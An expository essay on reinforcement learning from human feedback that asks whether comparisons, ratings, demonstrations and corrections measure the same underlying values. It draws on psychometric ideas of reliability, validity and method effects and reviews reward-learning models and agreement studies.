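# Do Different Kinds of Human Feedback Measure the Same Underlying Values?

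## Four kinds of human feedback and what it means to measure a value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule that separates good behaviour from bad. Most people can tell a more tactful email from a less tactful one, for example, without having a formula for tact. RLHF was used early on for control problems, became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and is now one part of the longer process that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its outputs and fit a function to those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the function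 scores highly.

The fitted function is the learned reward, which engineers usually call a reward model. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. During training, the assistant writes a reply, the learned reward scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the assistant may exploit weaknesses in the learned reward instead of improving. Developers can also use the scores without further training, by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. In both uses, the learned reward replaces human judges on replies that no person has seen, so any errors in how it represents people's values carry over into the system's behaviour.

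The learned reward is an estimate of the latent reward, which is how good an output really is by a person's values. Nobody observes the latent reward, so researchers infer it from several forms of feedback. Training methods mostly assume that all these forms carry information about the same latent reward.

### One reply, four judgments

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help him tell a friend that he can't lend her money. The assistant drafts a message of about 200 words that is kind, sensible and slow to reach the point. An annotator, whose job is to judge outputs, gives feedback on the draft in four ways.

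She sees the draft next to a second, curt one and picks the first. This is a comparison, a choice between outputs. Then she scores the first draft by itself on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives it a 4. This is a rating. (On the sample scale that Lambert prints, a 4 means correct, clear and useful, and a 3 means acceptable but nothing special.)

Next she writes the three-sentence message she would have wanted the assistant to produce. This is a demonstration, an example of good behaviour that does not start from the system's own attempt. Last, she edits the assistant's draft, cutting only the opening paragraph. This is a correction, an improved version of one particular output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines the same four kinds outside language, for agents that act in an environment. There, a demonstration is a stretch of expert behaviour,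 and a correction can be a push that moves a robot into the right position.

All four of her answers are sincere, but they differ on length. She preferred the longer draft to the shorter one and scored it well, then wrote a much shorter one herself. Perhaps she values warmth and the curt draft had none, in which case one set of values explains everything she did. Or perhaps typing is more work than reading, and her three sentences reflect that effort as much as her preference.

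### From judgments to a reward

Comparisons usually enter training through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts r until the choices that annotators actually made are as probable as possible. Only gaps matter here. Add 10 to every reward and no probability moves, so comparisons can establish that one reply is better than another but not that either is any good. Many versions multiply the gap by a rationality parameter, β, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer the winner as well, though Lambert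 notes that developers commonly discard the strength and keep only the direction.

The standard way to learn a reward from ratings is squared-error regression, which chooses the reward function r that minimizes the total of (v − r)², where v is the annotator's score. Metz and colleagues fit their ratings this way. The method uses the scores without adjustment, so an annotator's habit of never giving the top score affects the learned reward. Language model developers usually train on comparisons instead. They keep ratings as supplementary information or convert them into comparisons by pairing a highly rated reply with a lower-rated one.

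A demonstration calls for inference from chosen behaviour. The fitted reward should score what the person did at least as high as what she could have done instead. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w and features φ, then *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) expresses this as

$$w \cdot \big(\varphi(\text{demonstration}) - \varphi(\text{alternative})\big) \ge 0$$

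for every alternative from the same starting point. Metz and colleagues use a cheaper version and treat each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against random behaviour. In language models, demonstrations often bypass the reward altogether: the model simply learns to imitate replies that people wrote, in the stage that engineers call supervised fine-tuning.

To learn from a correction, we assume that the corrected output is better than the original. We can use the same inequality as for demonstrations, replacing the demonstration with the edited draft and the alternative with the assistant's draft, or we can enter the pair into the Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary comparison. In the example, the edit only deleted a paragraph, so fitting the model attributes the improvement to whatever that deletion changed.

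Three of these recipes end in a statement that one output is better than another, which makes it easy to pool the data and fit a single r, and a general formalism for doing so exists. Researchers who pool data this way have mostly worried about how noisy each kind of feedback is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) advises estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback instead of assuming a default, and reports that doing so improved the learned reward even when people's choices had systematic biases. However, β only describes how widely choices scatter around the latent reward, so it cannot represent a consistent bias toward, say, longer replies.

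### Constructs, and the term in the middle

Psychologists have long measured attributes they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. They call such an attribute a construct, and the quantity that represents it in a statistical model a latent variable. In RLHF, helpfulness is a construct, and the latent reward is the latent variable that represents it. Researchers can record only indicators, such as answers, scores and choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to RLHF and find that it relies on an unstated measurement model. The model assumes that each person has a preference about the output, that the annotation task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The last assumption holds when disagreement is mostly random error.

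Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure's scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is whether it measures the right thing. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden in *The concept of validity*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers may stay the same from week to week, but they measure informativeness, which she wasn't asked to judge.

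A simple equation holds the pieces together:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{construct} + \text{method effect} + \text{random error}$$

The method effect is the part of a score that comes from how it was collected. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, warns that the usual definition, variance beyond what the construct accounts for, is loose. Taken literally, it would count pure noise as a method effect and miss a bias that shifts every score by the same amount. For feedback data, it is more useful to treat the method effect as the part of a score that would recur if researchers collected the same kind of feedback again, but would change if they collected a different kind. A uniform shift in ratings does little harm by itself because it preserves the gaps between outputs, so the damaging method effects are those that favour some outputs over others.

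Random error is the easier problem because it shrinks with averaging. If ten annotators score the same reply and their random errors are independent, the variance of the error in their average is a tenth of what it was. A method effect that all ten share does not shrink at all. (One annotator's private quirk does average out across annotators. What stays is whatever the form of the question does to everybody.)

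*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) collects seven meta-analytic studies that split the variance of published social science measures into three parts. On average, constructs accounted for 41%, methods for 24% and random error for 33%. The measures covered subjects such as jobs, marketing and health care, so the figures can't be taken as estimates for AI feedback, but they can serve as a worked example. Suppose a feedback dataset had the same proportions and every annotator shared the method effect. Averaging ten independent answers would raise the construct's share from about 42% to 60%. Averaging more answers could raise it to at most about 63%, because the shared method effect would remain.

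Reliability checks will not reveal the problem, because a method effect is repeatable. *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* defines the reliability coefficient as the share of observed variance that comes from trait and method factors together, so a larger method effect raises the coefficient. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a case where the construct seems to explain 65% of the variance in a set of questionnaire items, above the customary threshold of 50%. But uncontrolled method effects account for 24 percentage points of that, so the true figure is 41%.

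The same thing can happen inside a learned reward. Suppose side-by-side comparison adds 0.5 to the apparent reward of whichever reply is longer, whatever its quality. Between two equally good replies, the longer one then wins 62% of the time. Twenty comparisons are too few to distinguish that from luck. With ten thousand, the win rate could be estimated to within about one percentage point, and the learned reward would include a precise estimate of a bonus that reflects nobody's values. More comparisons would not help, because each carries the same bonus, but another kind of feedback might if its flaws are different. Maul describes this logic using employees' skill at resolving conflicts, which a researcher can assess through self-reports, colleagues' reports and supervisors' reports. Psychologists have a standard layout for such checks called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which each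 of several constructs is measured by several methods.

### Measuring replies instead of people

In RLHF, the score describes the reply, and the annotator is part of the measuring instrument, together with the wording of the question and the layout of the screen. This differs from psychological tests such as intelligence tests, where the questions are the instrument and the score describes the test-taker.

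Psychology has an older tradition that works this way. In the 1950s the psychologist Thurstone illustrated it with handwriting in *The Measurement of Value*. People agree fairly well on which specimens are excellent, yet no physical measurement of the script captures what they are judging. Thurstone advised against asking a judge how good a single specimen is, because people differ enormously in how freely they use superlatives. Asking which of two specimens is better avoids the need for such words. This is an argument that ratings contain a method effect, and that comparisons avoid that particular one. The tradition never became as popular as mental testing, and Thurstone hesitated to call it "psychological measurement" for fear that readers would think of intelligence quotients and school grades.

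The two directions can start from the same data. *Scaling*, an encyclopedia entry on measurement in the social sciences, gives the example of people choosing between cups of coffee that differ only in sugar. One analysis ranks the cups from least to most preferred by that group of drinkers. Another orders the cups by sweetness and places each drinker at the sweetness they like best. Bradley-Terry is an analysis of the first kind.

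Reward learning uses both. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, researchers can measure the weights, such as how much this annotator cares about warmth compared with brevity. The weights are again a fact about a person, like a drinker's ideal sweetness, but the evidence is still what she did with particular replies. The weights matter because a demonstration, such as the message the annotator wrote from scratch, doesn't score any existing output. Researchers can check ratings against comparisons reply by reply, but to compare the demonstration with her other answers, they generally have to ask whether it implies the same trade-off between warmth and brevity as they do.

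### What a yes and a no would mean

If all four kinds of feedback measure the same underlying values, then for a given person or group and a given range of tasks, variation in a single latent reward produces the variation in all four. Differences in feedback among outputs with equal latent reward would be random. With enough data, ratings and comparisons would rank the same replies in the same order, and the feature weights inferred from each kind of feedback would agree up to a common multiplier. Poor agreement in a small sample would not show that the four kinds measure different values, because noise alone can cause it.

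If the answer is no, some disagreement between kinds of feedback would remain however much data researchers collected. In the mildest case, the kinds measure the same construct but with a stable method effect, such as a preference for longer replies in comparisons, which researchers could in principle estimate and remove. A more serious case is that they measure different constructs. A rating might reflect whether a reply is acceptable, while a demonstration might reflect what the annotator would say in her own voice. No statistical correction could turn these into one reward, so someone would have to decide which of them an AI system should pursue. It is also possible that no settled attribute exists for any kind of feedback to measure, in which case the first condition of Borsboom and colleagues fails. The answer may differ between attributes, since an annotator can have a firm view on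 whether a reply is clear but none on whether it is politically neutral.

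## The assumption that one reward lies behind all feedback

Pooling comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and corrections requires a rule for interpreting each of them as evidence about the same latent reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a very general rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to good behaviour. Even switching off a robot counts as a choice, because the person could have let it carry on.

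Their model has three ingredients besides the reward. The choice set, C, contains every option the person had. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but in a demonstration they are everything the person might have done, and the researcher has to guess what that includes. The grounding function, ψ, translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. Rewards apply only to behaviour, so a press of the off switch has no reward of its own, and ψ translates it into "what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still". The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better options. The probability that she picks option c* is then

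$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

With two options that each stand for themselves, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. More options only add terms to the denominator. Suppose three messages are possible, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. An annotator who compares the best message with the second best picks the best 73% of the time. If she instead writes a message from scratch, choosing among all three, she writes the best one 67% of the time.

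Jeon and colleagues justify the exponentials by considering a person who settles for options that fall short of the best one by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. They show that the formula gives the pattern that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy), and that each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

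The table applies the model to the four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the conclusion for a person who never makes a mistake.

| Kind of feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on the screen | Itself | The chosen output is at least as good as the other |
| Rating (nearest case: approve or disapprove) | Approval and disapproval | Approval: the output. Disapproval: the output the person expected | An approved output is at least as good as the expected one |
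| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | Itself | The demonstration is at least as good as every alternative |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The original output with that change | The chosen change is at least as good as every other change |

The rating row fits least well. Jeon and colleagues cover reward and punishment, not scales from 1 to 5, and a five-point scale would need a reference behaviour for every score. Jeon and colleagues also don't treat approval as a direct measure of how good a behaviour is, because experiments have found that people reward and punish a system relative to what they expected of it. An annotator who expects little from an assistant may therefore approve a draft that she would reject from a better assistant, even though the draft's reward is the same.

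Corrections in robotics need a more elaborate grounding. When a person pushes the robot's arm at one moment, ψ smoothly adjusts the rest of the planned motion to fit the push. For an edited email, it is simpler to compare the new draft with the old one, which Jeon and colleagues call "improvement".

The same r appears in every row. Only the choice set, the grounding and β can differ between kinds of feedback, so the model can represent few method effects. If comparing replies side by side makes raters favor longer ones, none of those three terms can capture the effect, so it is counted as part of r, as if people valued length.

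### Multiplying the evidence

To combine n pieces of feedback, researchers multiply their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i).$$

Each piece of feedback can have its own choice set, grounding and β. The learned reward is the r that makes the product of the feedback probabilities as large as possible or, in a Bayesian version, a probability distribution over possible rewards. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use the Bayesian version to teach a robot arm. Demonstrations give a rough estimate of the reward, and comparisons then refine it.

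Pooling different kinds of feedback can help a lot. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but ended up more precise. A mixture had both advantages. However, the simulated people gave all their feedback according to a single reward, so the result shows how much pooling can help if the assumption is true but isn't evidence that it is.

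Multiplication also requires local independence, which means that once the latent reward is fixed, an error in one piece of feedback must be unrelated to errors in the others. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume this for demonstrations, arguing that a person does not consider her earlier demonstrations when she gives a new one.

Suppose one of two drafts is better than the other by exactly 1 unit of reward, and we start with even odds on which. With β = 1, the annotator picks the better draft 73% of the time. She picks the longer one, so we now think it is better with 73% probability. She then scores both drafts and gives the longer one the higher score. If this second answer is as informative as the first and independent of it, the odds multiply (2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39) and our confidence rises to 88%.

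But perhaps she skimmed the shorter draft, missed its apology, and based both answers on that reading. Her second answer then only repeats the first, so our confidence should stay at 73%. If she reads the drafts afresh half the time and repeats her first answer the other half, our confidence should be 79%. If ten answers all rest on one reading, our confidence should still be only 73%, but treating them as independent would raise it to 99.995%.

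A lower β could compensate for a shared error, but only if we knew how many answers shared it. The right β is 1/2 for two copies of one answer and 1/10 for ten copies, so no single β for a kind of feedback would be right in both cases.

Overconfidence matters in practice because a confident system stops asking questions. The robot of Bıyık and colleagues stops when another answer no longer seems worth the person's time, so an error shared across the feedback could make it stop too early. Demonstrations can easily share errors. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, twenty demonstrations by one driver would make the robot nearly certain that the driver wants a driving style they don't want.

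Independence also fails when people choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it reveals that no available correction seemed good enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated this choice in a grid with lava, and the learner did better when it took the unused option into account. But when the simulated people chose the kind of feedback at random, a learner that treated their choice as deliberate did worse.

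### Summed reward or regret

The model also assumes that ψ correctly represents what the person is judging. This assumption is less trivial than it looks when people compare segments, which are short clips of an agent acting over several steps, even though each option in a comparison stands for itself. The usual method adds up the reward of the steps in each clip and assumes that people prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge a segment's regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

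Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that an agent can still collect from situation s. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal five steps away, and each step gives a reward of −1, so V*(s₀) is −5. Path A takes two steps toward the goal and path B takes two steps away from it. Both paths have a summed reward of −2, so someone who judges paths by summed reward is indifferent between them. After path A the goal is three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After path B it is seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, someone who judges paths by regret picks path A 98% of the time.

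Now suppose we see only the choices, and people pick path A 98% of the time. The reward we infer depends on what we assume they are judging. If they judge regret, a reward of −1 for every step explains the data. If they judge summed reward, path A must contain 4 more units of reward than path B, so each forward step must be worth 2 more than each backward step. A reward of 0 for stepping forward and −2 for stepping back would fit.

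On this map, the same route is best under both rewards. Then a tunnel opens one step behind the agent and leads straight to the goal. An agent penalized equally for every step takes the tunnel, while an agent penalized 2 for each backward step and nothing for forward steps takes the long way round.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They taught the workers a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money, then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because they had set the payoffs, they could compute both summed reward and regret for every drive, which is impossible when the latent reward is unknown. Regret predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.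 This means the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing.

This advantage is modest, and neither model predicts people well, but another result supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the drive that left the van in a better position. So people's answers seem to depend on where a segment ends as well as what happens during it.

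Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that training on summed reward can still work if people judge regret, because the standard method then learns the optimal advantage. This is a score of 0 for the best action in each situation and a negative score for anything worse, like the 0 and −2 above. An agent that treats these scores as rewards still finds the best behaviour in the environment where people gave the feedback. Real estimates of the scores contain errors, but treating them as rewards changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. The trouble in those runs came from an arbitrary tendency to finish tasks early or to avoid finishing them, so Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that mistaking advantage for reward is safe.

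For chatbots, the two models usually differ only in how their scores are interpreted. Developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step, in which case both models fit the same numbers to the same data and favour the same replies. A score could measure how good a reply is, or how far it falls short of the best possible reply to that prompt. On the second reading, an honest "I don't know" to an unanswerable question could score 0 while a decent answer to an easy question scores below 0.

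The distinction matters again when people judge long conversations or tasks with many steps, and researchers have not settled on a model for those judgments. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret as the basis of a training method for language models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model, in which people judge where a segment is heading if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, rather than if it behaves as well as possible.

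Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on what the person believes about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers a step to the left as a shortcut. If a learning algorithm uses the correct map and assumes she does too, it can explain her choice only by inferring that she values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the segment's total reward to a separate term for what the person expects to happen afterwards. They prove that, under their axioms, this separates her goals from her mistaken beliefs. If they are right about how people choose, comparisons of segments measure beliefs as well as values, and the standard method doesn't distinguish the two.

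The way people judge can also be changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people toward either model without changing the reward. Showing people each segment's summed reward or regret worked well, as did training them to judge by one of these quantities. Even rewording the question had an effect in some settings, though not for every model. An interface can therefore change people's choices without changing their values, which is a method effect.

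### What perfect data would still leave open

Even if people follow the assumed model exactly and give unlimited feedback, several rewards may still fit the data equally well, which statisticians call partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible for a range of data sources in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

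Comparisons between replies to the same prompt depend only on the differences between their rewards, so the rewards for each prompt are known only up to an added constant. A reply scored 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse in absolute terms than a reply scored 1 on another. Liu, Shi and Sun recommend fixing the constant by convention or using the scores only for relative comparisons. The unknown constant doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several replies to one prompt, but it does if the developer wants a cutoff score below which the assistant should decline to answer.

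In tasks that can end at different times, the wrong constant can make the agent fail. The comparisons in the path example fit rewards of 0 for a forward step and −2 for a backward step, but they fit +3 and +1 equally well. With +3 and +1, the agent earns reward at every step, so it has no reason to reach the goal.

Comparisons also can't separate the scale of the reward from β. The formula contains only their product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves each probability the same. An annotator who has strong preferences but answers carelessly can therefore give the same answers as one who has mild preferences and answers carefully.

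A person who never makes mistakes would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Skalse and colleagues point out that people mix up two options more often when the options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes helps show how far apart they are. Without mistakes, only the order can be recovered. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. A flawless judge of outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the gamble is a good idea only if the win is worth 11.

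In principle, ratings could determine both the constant and the scale of the reward if people could report a reply's exact reward. Skalse and colleagues analyse this ideal case. In practice, a score of 4 also depends on how the annotator uses the rating scale, so it is not an exact value.

What we can learn from demonstrations depends on how we assume people make mistakes. If the demonstrator always does the best thing, we learn only that it was the best. We would know that the annotator's three-sentence message has a higher reward than every other message, but not how the others rank or how far below it they fall. If she instead makes mistakes according to the formula with a known β, we could work out each version's reward, up to a constant per prompt, from how often she wrote it. That would require watching her write the same message thousands of times, and nobody collects demonstrations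 that way.

In tasks with several steps, even more reward functions fit the same demonstrations. For example, potential shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The bonuses along a route cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same even though the reward for every step may have changed. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of a risky action also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as long as the average stays the same.

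Skalse and colleagues don't analyse corrections separately. If we treat a correction as a comparison between the edited draft and the original, it leaves the same constant undetermined. We also can't learn anything from corrections about qualities that the edits never change. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person corrects a robot's route around a rug. Every possible correction still ends at the goal, so no correction can show that reaching the goal matters.

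These gaps are a reason to collect more than one kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone, provided each rules out something that the other allows. For example, one exact score per prompt would fix the constants that comparisons leave open. Skalse and colleagues also note that most sources they studied have similar gaps in a fixed environment, so combining them may help little there. These results assume that people behave as the models describe, and the delivery van experiment suggests that they may not.

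### A distance that ignores harmless differences

Two learned rewards can therefore have different numbers and still match in every way that matters. To find out whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same reward, researchers need a measure of difference that ignores arbitrary constants and scales. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides a family of such measures. For single replies, one of them subtracts the average score for each prompt from the scores for that prompt. It then divides each reward's results by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. The result runs from 0 for full agreement to 2 for exact opposites.

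Suppose we have learned three rewards for the refusal to lend money, each from a different kind of feedback:

| Reply | From comparisons | From ratings | From demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, kind draft | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Three-sentence message | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Curt draft | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the raw numbers, the comparison reward is about as far from the rating reward (3.9) as from the demonstration reward (4.1). Subtracting the averages gives (2, 1, −3) for comparisons, (1, 0.5, −1.5) for ratings and (−1, 3, −2) for demonstrations. The rating numbers are now exactly half the comparison numbers, so dividing each set by its size makes them identical, and the distance between them is 0. The comparison and demonstration numbers both have size √14, and so does their difference, (3, −2, −1), so the distance between them after dividing is 1. In this simple case the distance equals √(2(1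 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, which is 0.5 for comparisons and demonstrations.

For tasks with several steps, the subtraction also removes potential shaping and the shifting of reward between chance outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. They also prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by pursuing one reward when the other is correct, and that a large distance means some such loss is possible. In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, their distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

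The distance is hard to estimate from real data because sampling noise always pushes the estimate up. When Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with an altered but equivalent version of it, the true distance was 0 and their estimate was 0.9. An estimate of that size between a rating reward and a comparison reward could therefore come entirely from noise. To interpret it, researchers would also need to estimate the distance between two rewards learned from separate batches of the same kind of feedback.

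## Convergent validity: do ratings and comparisons agree about the same outputs

Convergent validity is agreement between methods meant to measure the same construct. If ratings and comparisons measure the same latent reward, an annotator comparing two replies should usually choose the one she rated higher.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs, while *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.90 between the two. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the researchers collected and counted the answers, and both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement was possible.

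### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.70, so 30% of their variation is random error, which doesn't correlate with anything. Suppose also that scores based on comparisons (how often each reply wins, for example) have a reliability of 0.80. Even if the repeatable parts of the two measures are identical, their observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.70 × 0.80) = 0.75. In general,

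$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{repeatable}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

The square root is there because reliability is a share of variance, while correlation works in standard deviations.

Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate what the correlation would be without random error, which is called the correction for attenuation. If the observed correlation between the two measures above is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

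The correction removes random error but not method effects. If ratings and comparisons have method effects that are equally large and unrelated to each other, a corrected correlation of 0.80 means that the construct accounts for 80% of the repeatable variation in each measure and method effects account for the other 20%. Interpreting the raw correlation of 0.60 the same way would double the estimated share from method effects to 40%.

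The formula also assumes that random errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same misreading affects both a score and a choice, the observed correlation rises, and with enough shared error the corrected value can exceed 1.

Averaging over annotators raises the ceiling. If one annotator's scores have reliability r, the average of k annotators has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

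Ratings sometimes have to be averaged across many annotators to be reliable. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a re-examination of benchmarks for emotionally expressive text, reports a reliability of 0.116 for a single annotator. Averaging its three annotators raises that to 0.282, so even an error-free second measure could be expected to correlate with the average at only √0.282 = 0.53.

Those figures count differences in how annotators use the scale as error. These differences were large, with the three annotators giving average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The ordinary correlation coefficient ignores them, and pairs of annotators correlated at 0.17 or 0.18. For one pair, a coefficient that penalizes different scale use put agreement slightly below chance. Which coefficient is appropriate depends on how developers use the scores. An annotator's habit of scoring high doesn't affect which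 of two replies gets the higher score if the same person scores both, but it can if different people score them.

### How often people repeat their own choices

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for comparisons of chatbot replies. Participants chose between two replies to a question from their own chat history, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply 68.0% of the time.

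People who had called one reply "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for those who had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the overall figure of 68% has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so in some of the other 32% of cases they may have had no preference the second time rather than switching to the other reply.

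This gives a rough ceiling for agreement between two kinds of feedback. Suppose a person has a settled preference in each pair, and each of her answers independently matches it with probability q and otherwise goes the other way. Two answers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.80, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the rate in the study. A rating and a comparison that each match the same preference 80% of the time would also agree only 68% of the time, even with no method effect.

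Experts who judge a narrower subject can be more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had specialists in Chinese painting compare pairs of works, and mixed in 30 repeated pairs for each specialist. Individual specialists gave the same verdict again between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. However, a pair could reappear after only ten others, so memory may have raised these figures.

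In many datasets, nobody judges the same item twice, so researchers measure agreement between different people instead. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each one. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

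The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well any model trained on these labels can do. That bound is too low if the experts are noisy judges of one shared answer. By the formula above, each expert would then find that answer 83% of the time, so a model that always found it would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. But if the experts want different things, there is no shared answer. Random error and differences of taste both lower agreement between people, so agreement tends to underestimate how reliable any one person is.

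### Ratings and choices from different people

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from early 2023. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored each reply alone from 1 to 7. Other workers saw both replies and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers by averaging the scores and taking the majority choice. To compare the two methods, they counted the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one and equal scores as a tie.

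The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first reply | Choice: second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first reply** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second reply** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two kinds of feedback gave the same verdict in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. That leaves 59.4% disagreement, the source of the headline figure. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI annotator it also tested, but its tables show the reverse.)

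Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is about whether one reply is better at all. In 45.0% of pairs, one kind of feedback produced a tie and the other produced a winner. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one reply and the comparisons favoured the other. Bansal and colleagues write that 60% of the data can yield "contradictory preferences", which overstates their finding.

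Some of the ties come from rounding. The paper's worked examples show average scores rounded to whole numbers. A reply with scores of 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.33, and one with scores of 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.67. Both round to 4, so the pair becomes a tie even though the raw scores favoured the first reply.

When people all use the same method, their disagreements also tend to involve ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the share is 76%.

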